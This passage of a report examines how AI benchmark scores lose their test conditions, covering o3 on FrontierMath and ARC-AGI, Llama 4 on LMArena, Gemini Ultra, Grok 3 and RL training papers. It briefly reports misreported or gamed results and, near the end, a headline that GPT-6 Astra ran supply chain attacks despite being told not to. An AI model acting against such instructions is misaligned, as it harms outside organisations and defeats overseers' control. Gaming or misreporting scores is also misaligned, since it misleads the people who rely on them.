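- Meta ran DeepSWE with mini-swe-agent at maximum effort, according to the software consultancy Tenten. For another coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it used an internal framework. Tenten adds that nobody had independently confirmed the DeepSWE score.
- OpenAI states that its table shows each model's best score at any effort level. The only note attached to the coding results concerns a benchmark called FrontierCode, where Astra received extra instructions to avoid unnecessary test files and produce clean code. OpenAI quotes the instructions in full, but no note in the table names the scaffold for DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench.

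Developers can provide more detail than this. For an earlier Muse Spark model, Meta listed the two tools the agent had on SWE-bench, the number of attempts per problem, and the three problems whose tests it had repaired.

Marie also noticed that OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeated four of Anthropic's published scores, which he takes as strong evidence of copying. Two of those scores have since changed in OpenAI's table, from 42.0% to 44.5% for Fable 5 and from 52.3% to 52.6% for Opus 5. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI revised several figures after publication, so a reader of this table may also need to know when it was copied.

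AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, shows how far such tables can disagree, because two models appear in both Meta's and OpenAI's. Muse Spark's own score is from Meta's *Muse Spark* page:

| Model | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 49.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 18.1% |

Astra looks stronger than Muse Spark when each is compared with Opus 5. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than 14 points in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark is slightly behind Opus 5 in Meta's. But Muse Spark's score in Meta's table is 8 points higher than Astra's in OpenAI's, so someone who compared only those two scores would rank Muse Spark first. The comparison with Opus 5 assumes that each company tested its new model and the rivals in the same way, and according to Meta's notes, the rivals' scores may come from several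 sources.

Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, found a different order again on its own index of coding agents. TNW reports that Fable 5.1, the lowest of the four on DeepSWE, had the top score of 70, while Astra in Codex scored 67. The index combines different tests, so it doesn't prove any DeepSWE score wrong, but it does give a buyer reason not to rely on Muse Spark's 8-point DeepSWE lead when choosing between it and Fable 5.1.

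## What happened when the task set or the model version was not passed on?

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new reasoning model, o3, and reported that it had solved a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. The chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* shows o3 at 25.2% and the best earlier model at 2.0%. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, published its own result for the released model. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that this score was closer to 10%.

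### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI ran the December test itself, so Epoch AI could only guess at the reasons for the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three: a different set of problems, more computation and a stronger scaffold. A fourth explanation is that the two tests used different models. The evidence for each is uneven:

- *Different model*: OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which had also tested o3 in December, that the released o3 was not the same model. That confirmation concerns ARC Prize's test, but it very probably applies to FrontierMath too. Candid.Technology reports an explanation from Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, who said that the company had optimised the released version for real use and speed.
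- *More computation*: this is confirmed, although the amount is unknown. When OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, presented the score, he said that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of work on each problem before answering.
- *Different problems*: Epoch AI used 290 problems from February 2025. It suggests that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, but OpenAI's choice is unconfirmed.
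- *Stronger scaffold*: this is only Epoch AI's suggestion.

The change of problems alone can hardly explain the gap. Suppose OpenAI did use the 180 problems and o3 solved 45 of them. If Epoch AI kept all of these problems in the larger set, a model that gave the same answers would score at least 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it failed every new problem. But Epoch AI moved ten problems out of the scored set to make them public. If o3 had solved all ten, the minimum would fall to 35/290, about 12%, which is still above 10%. The model, the computation or the scaffold therefore probably accounts for much of the difference, but nobody has published a run that separates their effects.

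Even the 45 is an approximation, because 45 out of 180 is 25.0% and 46 is 25.6%, and neither matches OpenAI's 25.2%. That score may be an average over several runs, or there may not have been exactly 180 problems.

Epoch AI had faced the same difficulty with o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment on that gap: "We lack full insight into their methods." On OpenAI's figures, the smaller model scored seven points higher than the December o3. A reader who doesn't know the conditions of both runs can't tell whether the higher score reflects progress or a different test.

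### The o3 that ARC Prize tested

ARC Prize's older benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of grid puzzles in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results of the December test, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives those of the released model on the same semi-private set of 100 puzzles:

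| Model | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (December 2024) | High compute | 87.5% |
| o3-preview (December 2024) | Low compute | 75.7% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Low reasoning effort | 41% |

ARC Prize only later used the name "o3-preview". In December the model was called o3, so someone who looked up "o3 on ARC-AGI" in May 2025 could find any of these four scores. The word "low" doesn't show which model a score belongs to, because it refers to the number of answers generated per puzzle for the preview and to a setting that customers can choose for the released model. The preview's low-compute run cost about $26 per puzzle and its high-compute run about $4,560.

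ARC Prize lists five differences between the preview and the released o3. The released o3 is a different model, can process images, has less computation available, and has had extra training for chat and other products. It was also not trained directly on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, whereas OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of them. Training on these puzzles is legitimate because they exist for that purpose, but it makes the preview's score a poorer guide to how a model handles a kind of puzzle it has never practised. ARC Prize disclosed this training in December and said that it had not yet tested a version without it.

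On the day OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize added a notice to the top of its December post that the released version was not the one it had tested. The notice corrected the post, but not the articles and slides that had already copied the 87.5% score. In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, objects that customers could not readily get the results OpenAI had reported under the same name. His complaint about the name is fair, but it doesn't show that the December score was false, because ARC Prize had verified it for the model and settings it tested.

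### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick, in the same month. In its announcement, Meta reported a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. That rating put Maverick second. The announcement attributed the rating to an experimental chat version, which was not the version developers could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking, behind models that were many months old.

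LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected of developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the paired answers so that people could judge for themselves, and revised its rules. A Meta spokesperson said that the company tries many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained the models on test questions.

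Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026, after leaving the company, that the team had fudged the results a little and used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun ran a research group rather than the Llama 4 team, and he had fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership, so his remark is not conclusive evidence of what the team intended. His claim about different models fits what LMArena found. If he is also right about the team's intent, this was deliberate misreporting as well as a lost test condition.

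Meta's announcement included the word "experimental", so a careful reader could have noticed the difference. A reader of the leaderboard's top ten, or of a headline about second place, was much less likely to. A developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one ranked, although no published account identifies anyone who did. The documented consequences are the corrected ranking and LMArena's new rules.

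### Scores on part of a task set

ARC Prize never obtained a full score for the released o3 at high reasoning effort. Marcus quotes Mike Knoop of ARC Prize as saying that repeated timeouts had used up a budget of more than $50,000. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those answers were right.

The 82% is close to the preview's 87.5%, but it covers only the 37 puzzles for which answers came back. About 30 of those were solved, so the score on all 100 could lie anywhere from 30% to 93%. The 37 were not a fair sample either. ARC Prize found that the answers that came back first were more often right, and that weaker models tended to fail the puzzles for which no answer came back. It published the 82% for transparency, kept it off the leaderboard and asked people not to report it. The partial scores also ranked the models differently. At high effort, the smaller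 o4-mini got 89% of its 29 returned puzzles right, compared with o3's 82%. At medium effort, with nearly all the answers in, o4-mini scored 42% and o3 scored 53%.

OpenAI's own results for o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified cover 477 of the 500 tasks, because, as Epoch AI reports, the company had trouble with its infrastructure. Here the gap is much smaller, and a reader can work out its greatest possible effect. If a model solves a share p of the 477, it has solved 477p tasks. On the other 23, it could solve none or all. Its score on all 500 therefore lies between

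477p / 500 = 0.954p

and

(477p + 23) / 500 = 0.954p + 0.046

A model that scores 70% on the 477 tasks would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set. The range is 4.6 points wide whatever the model scores on the 477. If the missing tasks are about as hard as the rest, the score stays at 70%. If the model solves them half as often, it falls to 68.4%.

The extremes are unlikely. OpenAI left out tasks because of its machines, not because the model took too long, so there is less reason than in ARC Prize's case to expect the missing tasks to be the hard ones. But tasks that are difficult to set up might also be harder to solve, and an outsider could check this only with the list of the 23 missing tasks.

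Models tested on the same 477 tasks can still be compared on those tasks, but models tested on different subsets are harder to compare. If one model scores 72% on 477 of the 500 tasks and another scores 70% on 489, their scores on the full set could range from 68.7% to 73.3% and from 68.5% to 70.7%, respectively. These ranges overlap, so the two-point lead doesn't establish which model would solve more of the 500 tasks, even before allowing for chance.

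Some evaluators count missing tasks as failures, which gives the lowest score the model could have received. In July 2025, Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on 48 FrontierMath problems from Tier 4, the hardest. The connection failed on 8 of them, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong because it was short of time. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. If it had solved those 8 as well, it would have scored 19%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, whose host also had frequent errors, Epoch AI instead drew 100 problems at random from the easier tiers and retried each until it finished. Random sampling makes the score less precise but doesn't favour easy or hard problems, so it is the better way to run an incomplete test for comparing models.

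A model's developer may also have access to some of a benchmark's problems but not others. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems, which Fortune (2025) described as a bit of a scandal when it came to light. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 scored Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of those it doesn't, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on them, though Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant. The overall score was 38%, so on sets this small, the choice of subset can raise or lower a score substantially.

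### FrontierMath before and after its correction

An evaluator can change a benchmark's problems and keep its name. Epoch AI had estimated from second reviews of a sample that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained errors. In May 2026, it announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set appeared on June 12, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

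In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Two of the remaining 43 are public, so scores are now based on 41 problems instead of 48. If every faulty problem caused correct answers to be marked wrong, only about 29 of the old 48 could be scored properly, and someone who solved every problem would have scored about 60%. Some errors may have been less serious, but the highest achievable score was probably still well below 100%.

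GPT-5.5 has a score on both scales. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 35.4% in April, before the correction, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% on v2:

| Model | Tier 4, old set | Tier 4, v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Below 10% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |

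The corrections probably explain most of GPT-5.5's rise, though perhaps not all. The model had solved 17 of the old 48 problems. If it repeated those answers and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. Some of the remaining rise may come from chance or different run settings. The higher score may even belong to a different model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation. It scored 39.6% on the old set and could have reached 76% in the same way.

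Comparing a score in the first column with one in the second mixes the models' progress with the repair of the test. OpenAI labels Astra's 97.6% as v2 in its results table, but the announcement's opening text gives 98% on "FrontierMath Tier 4" with no version. A reader who compared that figure with the one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement would see a rise from 35% to 98% in under five months, a gain of 62 points, whereas the gain on v2 is about 23 points.

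The Decoder made a comparison of this kind to show how fast Anthropic's models had improved, setting Fable 5's 88% against Opus 4.5's score of below 10% from early 2026. Epoch AI had not yet released v2 then, so the lower score must come from the old set, on which Opus 4.5 had solved at most 4 of the 48 problems. By the same reasoning as for GPT-5.5, it might reach 16 of 41, or 39%, on v2. The improvement is large either way, but it could be about 50 points rather than 80.

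Mixing task sets can also distort rankings. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max with 46.3% on v2 directly above an entry for GPT-5.5 Pro from April 2026. The GPT-5.5 Pro entry can only come from the old task set, and the site gives its harness as "Not recorded". On v2, GPT-5.5 is almost 30 points ahead of Qwen. The site prints a version next to the Qwen score but still sorts both entries into one list.

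"Old set" is a simplification, because the test changed between versions. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem and raised the version number to 1.1.0, although the problems were the same. It reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026, it repaired two Tier 4 problems and raised the number to 1.1.4. It could regrade the stored answers to one of them, but the other had an error in the problem statement, so it reran models on that problem, and only those that had scored over 10%. This was sensible, since a weak model was unlikely to solve the repaired problem, but two scores from the same table could still rest on slightly different tests. Epoch AI publishes these changes in a log, so anyone who knows which version a score came from can look them up.

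### An index that changed four days after a launch

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. OpenAI's September 3, 2026 launch table for Astra used version 4.1.1 of the index. On September 7, Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, and Astra's score fell from 61 to 53, although the model had not become worse. The scale of a composite index changes whenever its publisher replaces a test, makes one harder or changes the weights.

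Subtracting eight points from every old score would not make the old and new scores comparable, because the models' scores fell by different amounts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.7 to 61.2 in version 4.1.1, but the two tied at 53 in version 4.3, a drop of almost 13 points for Fable 5.1 and about eight for Astra.

An invented example shows how replacing a test can reverse a ranking when neither model has changed. Model X scores 90 and 40 on the two tests in an index, and model Y scores 80 and 44, so X leads with an average of 65 to Y's 62. The publisher then replaces the first test, which has become too easy, with a harder one on which X scores 20 and Y scores 26. The averages become 30 and 35, which puts Y ahead. Neither version of the index is wrong, because they give weight to different abilities.

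A lead in index points therefore applies only within one version of the index. In April, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was 3 points ahead of its nearest rivals. The size of that lead is not enough to work out how far Astra has moved beyond GPT-5.5. A reader needs both models' scores from the same version. The same applies to METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete, because METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026.

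The mistake is easiest to make with a new model. Suppose one scores 58 in version 4.3. A buyer who compares that with Astra's score in OpenAI's launch table would conclude that the new model is three points behind. It is five points ahead when both are scored in version 4.3.

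## What happened when sampling settings were not passed on?

In December 2023, Google announced its Gemini models and reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, called Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the test. The launch chart compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4, at 86.4%. But Google had sampled 32 answers with written-out reasoning from Ultra for each question, while OpenAI had given GPT-4 one attempt per question, with five worked examples in the prompt. Google ran its own tests of GPT-4 only where OpenAI had not published a score, according to the chart's caption.

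### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 under the same settings

Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives scores for both models under matching methods:

| How the model answers | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single most probable answer, in Google's own runs | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Most common of 32, with a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

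Ultra leads GPT-4 only with the fallback. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a two-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but 84.0% against 84.2% is a tie. OpenAI measured GPT-4's 86.4% itself. Google's score for GPT-4 with a single answer was two points lower, so part of GPT-4's lead in the top row may come from differences between the companies' set-ups.

The model answers each question 32 times. If the most common answer has a large enough share of the votes, that answer counts. Otherwise the evaluator discards the vote and falls back on the single most probable answer the model gives without any reasoning. With a threshold of 60%, for example, 24 matching answers would settle the question, but 14 would not. Google chose the actual threshold on a separate set of questions.

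Ultra scored one point higher with the plain vote than with a single answer, and six points higher with the vote and fallback. The fallback must therefore have corrected at least 5% of the questions, on which the vote was wrong and the single answer was right. For GPT-4, the fallback gave no improvement over the plain vote. A developer that works out a method on its own model may well end up with one that suits that model best.

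The claim that Ultra outperforms human experts depends on the same setting. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" puts expert performance at 89.8%, which Ultra passes only with the fallback. When Ultra gives one answer after five examples, it scores six points below the expert figure.

The 90.0% is still a valid score, and someone willing to pay for 32 answers per question could reasonably prefer Ultra, but ordinary users got only one answer. In *Gemini 1.0*, TheZvi noticed that Ultra's lead depended on the 32 samples and wondered when Google would build such a method into its products.

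Pichai and Hassabis mentioned a "new benchmark approach", and the technical report labels each score with its method, but later accounts omitted the method or got it wrong. The summary of Statista's *Comparison of math benchmarks between Google's Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-4* puts Ultra ahead on MMLU without mentioning a setting. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the claim misleading but describes the method as prompting with "32 examples". That would mean a longer prompt, whereas Google had sampled many answers to the same question.

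### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3 and tested it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% and states that it comes from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem ("cons@64"). xAI's chart showed two Grok 3 models ahead of o3-mini-high, OpenAI's best available model on this test. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score with 64 attempts, as TechCrunch reported in *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025).

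Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the scores with and without the vote:

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | – |

On single attempts, o3-mini-high leads both Grok models. The vote also reverses the order of xAI's own two models. o3-mini-high's leads are small, since Grok 3 mini trails it by 4.6 points, less than one and a half of the competition's 30 problems. OpenAI's 86.6% also came from an outside site, MathArena, which may have used a different prompt. The single-attempt scores therefore don't establish that OpenAI's model was better, only that xAI's chart hadn't shown that the Grok models were.

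Igor Babuschkin of xAI rejected the criticism, replying that xAI "just used the same method you guys used" (LatestLY, *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*). Tech Edition points out that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared OpenAI's own models. That makes them a weaker precedent for xAI's chart, but a reader who compares an old model's single attempt with a new model's vote across several attempts will still overestimate the progress.

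xAI also had results that didn't need the vote. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini-high on the previous year's AIME, on GPQA and on LiveCodeBench. The same article calls the extra computation "unspecified", although xAI had specified 64 attempts for AIME 2025, and LatestLY prints the setting as "cons@24".

### How settings become part of a training gain

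A company choosing between finished models can run its own test. Researchers choosing a training method depend more on published scores, because repeating someone else's training usually costs far more than repeating a test. In his course on training language models, Lambert tells students that benchmark scores drive every training decision the course covers, from the data mix to which checkpoint to release.

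Since early 2025, much of this research has been on reinforcement learning (RL) for mathematics. The model attempts problems, a program rewards correct final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A paper on a new RL method usually reports the scores of the base model (the model before this training) and the trained model, and attributes the difference to the method.

This works only if the settings suit both models. Take AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so that each is worth 3.3 points. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a base model writes long solutions and a limit of 3,000 tokens cuts many of them off, while a limit of 32,000 lets it finish. RL under the short limit has taught the trained model to be brief:

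| Model | 3,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 solved (16.7%) | 9 solved (30.0%) |
| Trained model | 8 solved (26.7%) | 10 solved (33.3%) |

A paper that tests the base model with the short limit and the trained model with the long one would report a gain of five problems, or 16.7 points. That gain has two parts:

reported gain = (trained, long − base, long) + (base, long − base, short) = 1 + 4 problems

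Training accounts for only one of the five problems. The other four come from the limit, and anyone could have gotten them without training the model.

Using the same token limit for both models does not fully solve this. With 3,000 tokens each, the trained model solves three more problems than the base model, because training has taught it to work within the limit. This helps users who need short answers, but it is weak evidence of better mathematical reasoning, since most of the advantage disappears when the base model has enough tokens to finish.

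The prompt can also affect the score. A base model is trained to continue text, so it may not answer a question in the required form if the prompt contains only the question. As RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* explains, evaluators therefore add worked examples to a base model's prompt, typically five for MMLU and eight for GSM8K. Without these examples, RL can raise the score just by teaching the model how to present its answer.

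### Retesting the models with equal care

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, listed the settings used to produce the AIME 2024 scores of 21 open models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs per score from 1 to 64. They could list none of these settings for one model, MiniMath-R1.

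They then measured how much such choices matter, using nine small models. On AIME 2024, the same model's score varied by up to 15 points across 20 runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. Changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top_p, a setting that restricts the model to its more probable words, moved them by up to 8. One model's score differed by 8 points between computing clusters.

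A single run on 30 problems is therefore a poor basis for comparing methods. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many RL papers, had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If two models both vary this much, the difference between single runs must be about 13 points, or four problems, to be statistically significant. With ten runs of each, a difference of about 4 points between their averages is enough. If a team tests ten equally good versions once each and publishes the best score, that score will on average be about 7 points too high by luck alone.

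For their main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, on the same type of rented machine, with the same software for reading the answers. They averaged ten runs on each AIME and three on larger tests such as MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. To treat the models equally, they looked for the best temperature and top_p for each one and kept those values across tests. The length limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math, an open mathematics model from Alibaba.

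These are the scores of DeepSeek's model and of seven versions that other teams had trained further with RL:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
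| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME and two other tests. On AIME 2024, gains of 0.2 to 2.6 points remained, which could be due to chance. DeepScaleR kept a gain of about 8 points on both AIME editions, which Hochlehnert and colleagues consider robust.

Hochlehnert and colleagues overstate the case against the other methods in one of their charts. They compare the trained models' averages with the spread of the base model's single runs, and conclude from the overlap that the methods do not significantly outperform the base model. But an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. Judged against the spread of ten-run averages, the gains on AIME 2024 of 7.6 points for FastCuRL and 6.0 for STILL-3 are too large to be random variation in the answers. The evidence against STILL-3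 is its small gains on the other tests. FastCuRL's gain falls to 4.7 points on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign that it had become too specialised in the older tests.

RL did more for models that had not already learned to reason at length. Three RL methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, trained with a more conventional recipe, scored 82.9%. A team choosing a method from these figures would conclude that RL works but has not yet caught up with the conventional recipe. One exception is Open Reasoner Zero, which starts from a different Qwen model and beat the instruction-tuned version on five of six tests.

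Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, held up best. OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the more mature method. Their comparison can't show that it is better in general, because OpenThinker learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning, and a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate.

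### Gains from random rewards

In May 2025, a series of RL papers reported that models improved even with one training example, with no outside reward, or with random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular ones in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared each paper's score for its base model with the official score or the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues, and found that most of the papers had reported too low a score for the base model. They ran no models themselves, but where a paper gave some of its settings, they tried to guess which one had lowered the score. Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two critiques are not independent.

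Their main example is *Spurious Rewards*, which used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper put the base model at about 49% on MATH-500, against 64.3% in the standardised test. Adding each claimed gain to 49% gives the trained model's score, and subtracting 64.3% from that gives the gain over the higher baseline:

| What training rewarded | Claimed gain | Trained model's score | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
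| Correct answers | 28.8 points | 77.8% | 13.5 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 points | 75.5% | 11.2 points |
| Wrong answers | 24.6 points | 73.6% | 9.3 points |
| Random choice | 21.4 points | 70.4% | 6.1 points |
| Correct format only | 16.4 points | 65.4% | 1.1 points |

The correction takes about 15 points off every gain, which changes how the rewards compare. In the paper, random rewards produced three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Measured against the higher baseline, they produce less than half, and rewarding the format produces almost no gain. On the corrected figures, the quality of the reward matters a good deal, contrary to the paper's surprising claim that it hardly matters.

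A reader of the post pointed out that the table takes the base model's score from one set-up and the trained models' scores from another. If better settings added 15 points to every model, trained or not, the original gains would all be correct. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally retest all the models in one set-up, but knew of no released checkpoints. The reader reached a milder verdict, that the papers "provide insufficient evidence to be confident in their conclusions".

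The higher baseline looks solid, because two other papers had measured the same base model at 63.6% and 64.8%. Good settings probably help the base model much more than the trained one. If they added 15 points to both, the model trained on correct answers would rise from 77.8% to about 93%, but the three other RL versions of this base model reached only 76.5% to 79.4% in the standardised test. This evidence is indirect and weaker than a retest, because the training recipes differed.

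The other papers seem to have had similar problems. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the complaint against each:

- A paper on training with a single example reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The critics blame an unsuitable temperature for the low starting score. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the base model at 51.7%, which would leave about 22 of the 38 points. That is still a large gain from one example.
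- In a paper that rewarded the model's own confidence, the base model lost marks on GSM8K because it did not follow the required answer format. With the more usual boxed format, it scored higher than the trained model.
- A paper called *Verifree* used a temperature of 0, although the documentation for Qwen3, the model family it tested, warns against this.

Chandak and colleagues admit that some of their comparisons are not fully fair, because Alibaba's official scores come from prompts with worked examples and the papers often used none. But they argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without any training. This is a reasonable test of that claim, but researchers may have other reasons to study training with random rewards. If it draws out abilities the model already had, that is an interesting finding about the model even when a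 prompt can do the same.

Later work has looked for other causes of the inflated gains. *Spurious Rewards* itself noted that its odd rewards often failed with models from other families, such as Llama 3. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results to "model–task alignment", roughly how capable the model is at the task before RL begins. On this account, some of the surprising gains are real but don't carry over to other models and tasks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) identifies another mismatch in the settings, where the trained model gets a larger sampling budget than the base model. It also warns that RL can turn "I don't know" into a confident guess. Guessing can raise the score on a test that gives no credit for abstaining, even if the model has learned no mathematics.

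The two critiques document a change in published conclusions, but neither names a team that adopted or dropped a training method because of an inflated gain. Both also concern small open models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how well RL works for the largest developers.

### Reflection 70B

Faulty evaluation code can exaggerate the gain from a training method even when every setting is recorded. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. He had built it from Meta's Llama 3.1 using "reflection tuning", which trains a model to check its answers before giving them. Outside testers could not reproduce his scores, and some accused him of fraud.

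A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) quotes him as saying he "found a bug in the initial code". The evaluation software had mishandled responses from an outside service. After the fix, the score on the mathematics test MATH fell from 79.7% to 70.8% and the GSM8K score fell from 99.2% to 95.2%, while the MMLU score rose by a point.

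A list of temperatures and token limits would not have revealed this fault. Chaudhary released the model, the training data and the evaluation code so that others could check the results. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, remained sceptical. Chaudhary had claimed to reproduce all but two of the original scores, but Jin pointed out that at least four had changed.

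## Have lost conditions changed safety and release decisions?

There seems to be no public record of a developer releasing a model, or holding one back, because a benchmark score had lost its test conditions. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because developers publish little about these decisions beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a safeguards section for two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but this is a public summary of the internal report that OpenAI's leadership relied on when it approved the launch. OpenAI explained its rating of Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High" in its framework, by citing its whole investigation rather than any single score.

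Scores inform these decisions but rarely settle them alone. OpenAI's card lists four biology and chemistry tests, each with a threshold for High capability. GPT-6 Sol passed two thresholds and missed two, one by 0.8 points, but OpenAI still treated the model as High. Scores affected the testing of GPT-6 Luna more directly. It scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests, so OpenAI did not run the separate tests for Critical capability. That reasoning is sound only if both models were tested under the same conditions.

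In the cases below, we call a changed decision "documented" if a public statement records what an organisation stopped or changed and which test condition was involved. We call it "claimed" if the organisation says what its judgement rested on but outsiders can't check this, and "inferred" if the only evidence of a link is the timing or the numbers.

### Tests that stopped because of the set-up

In the documented cases, developers halted testing, not releases. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its cyber evaluations had affected three real organisations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. The mistake therefore concerned a tool permission and arose between Anthropic and the environment's supplier, before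 anyone had a score to report. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

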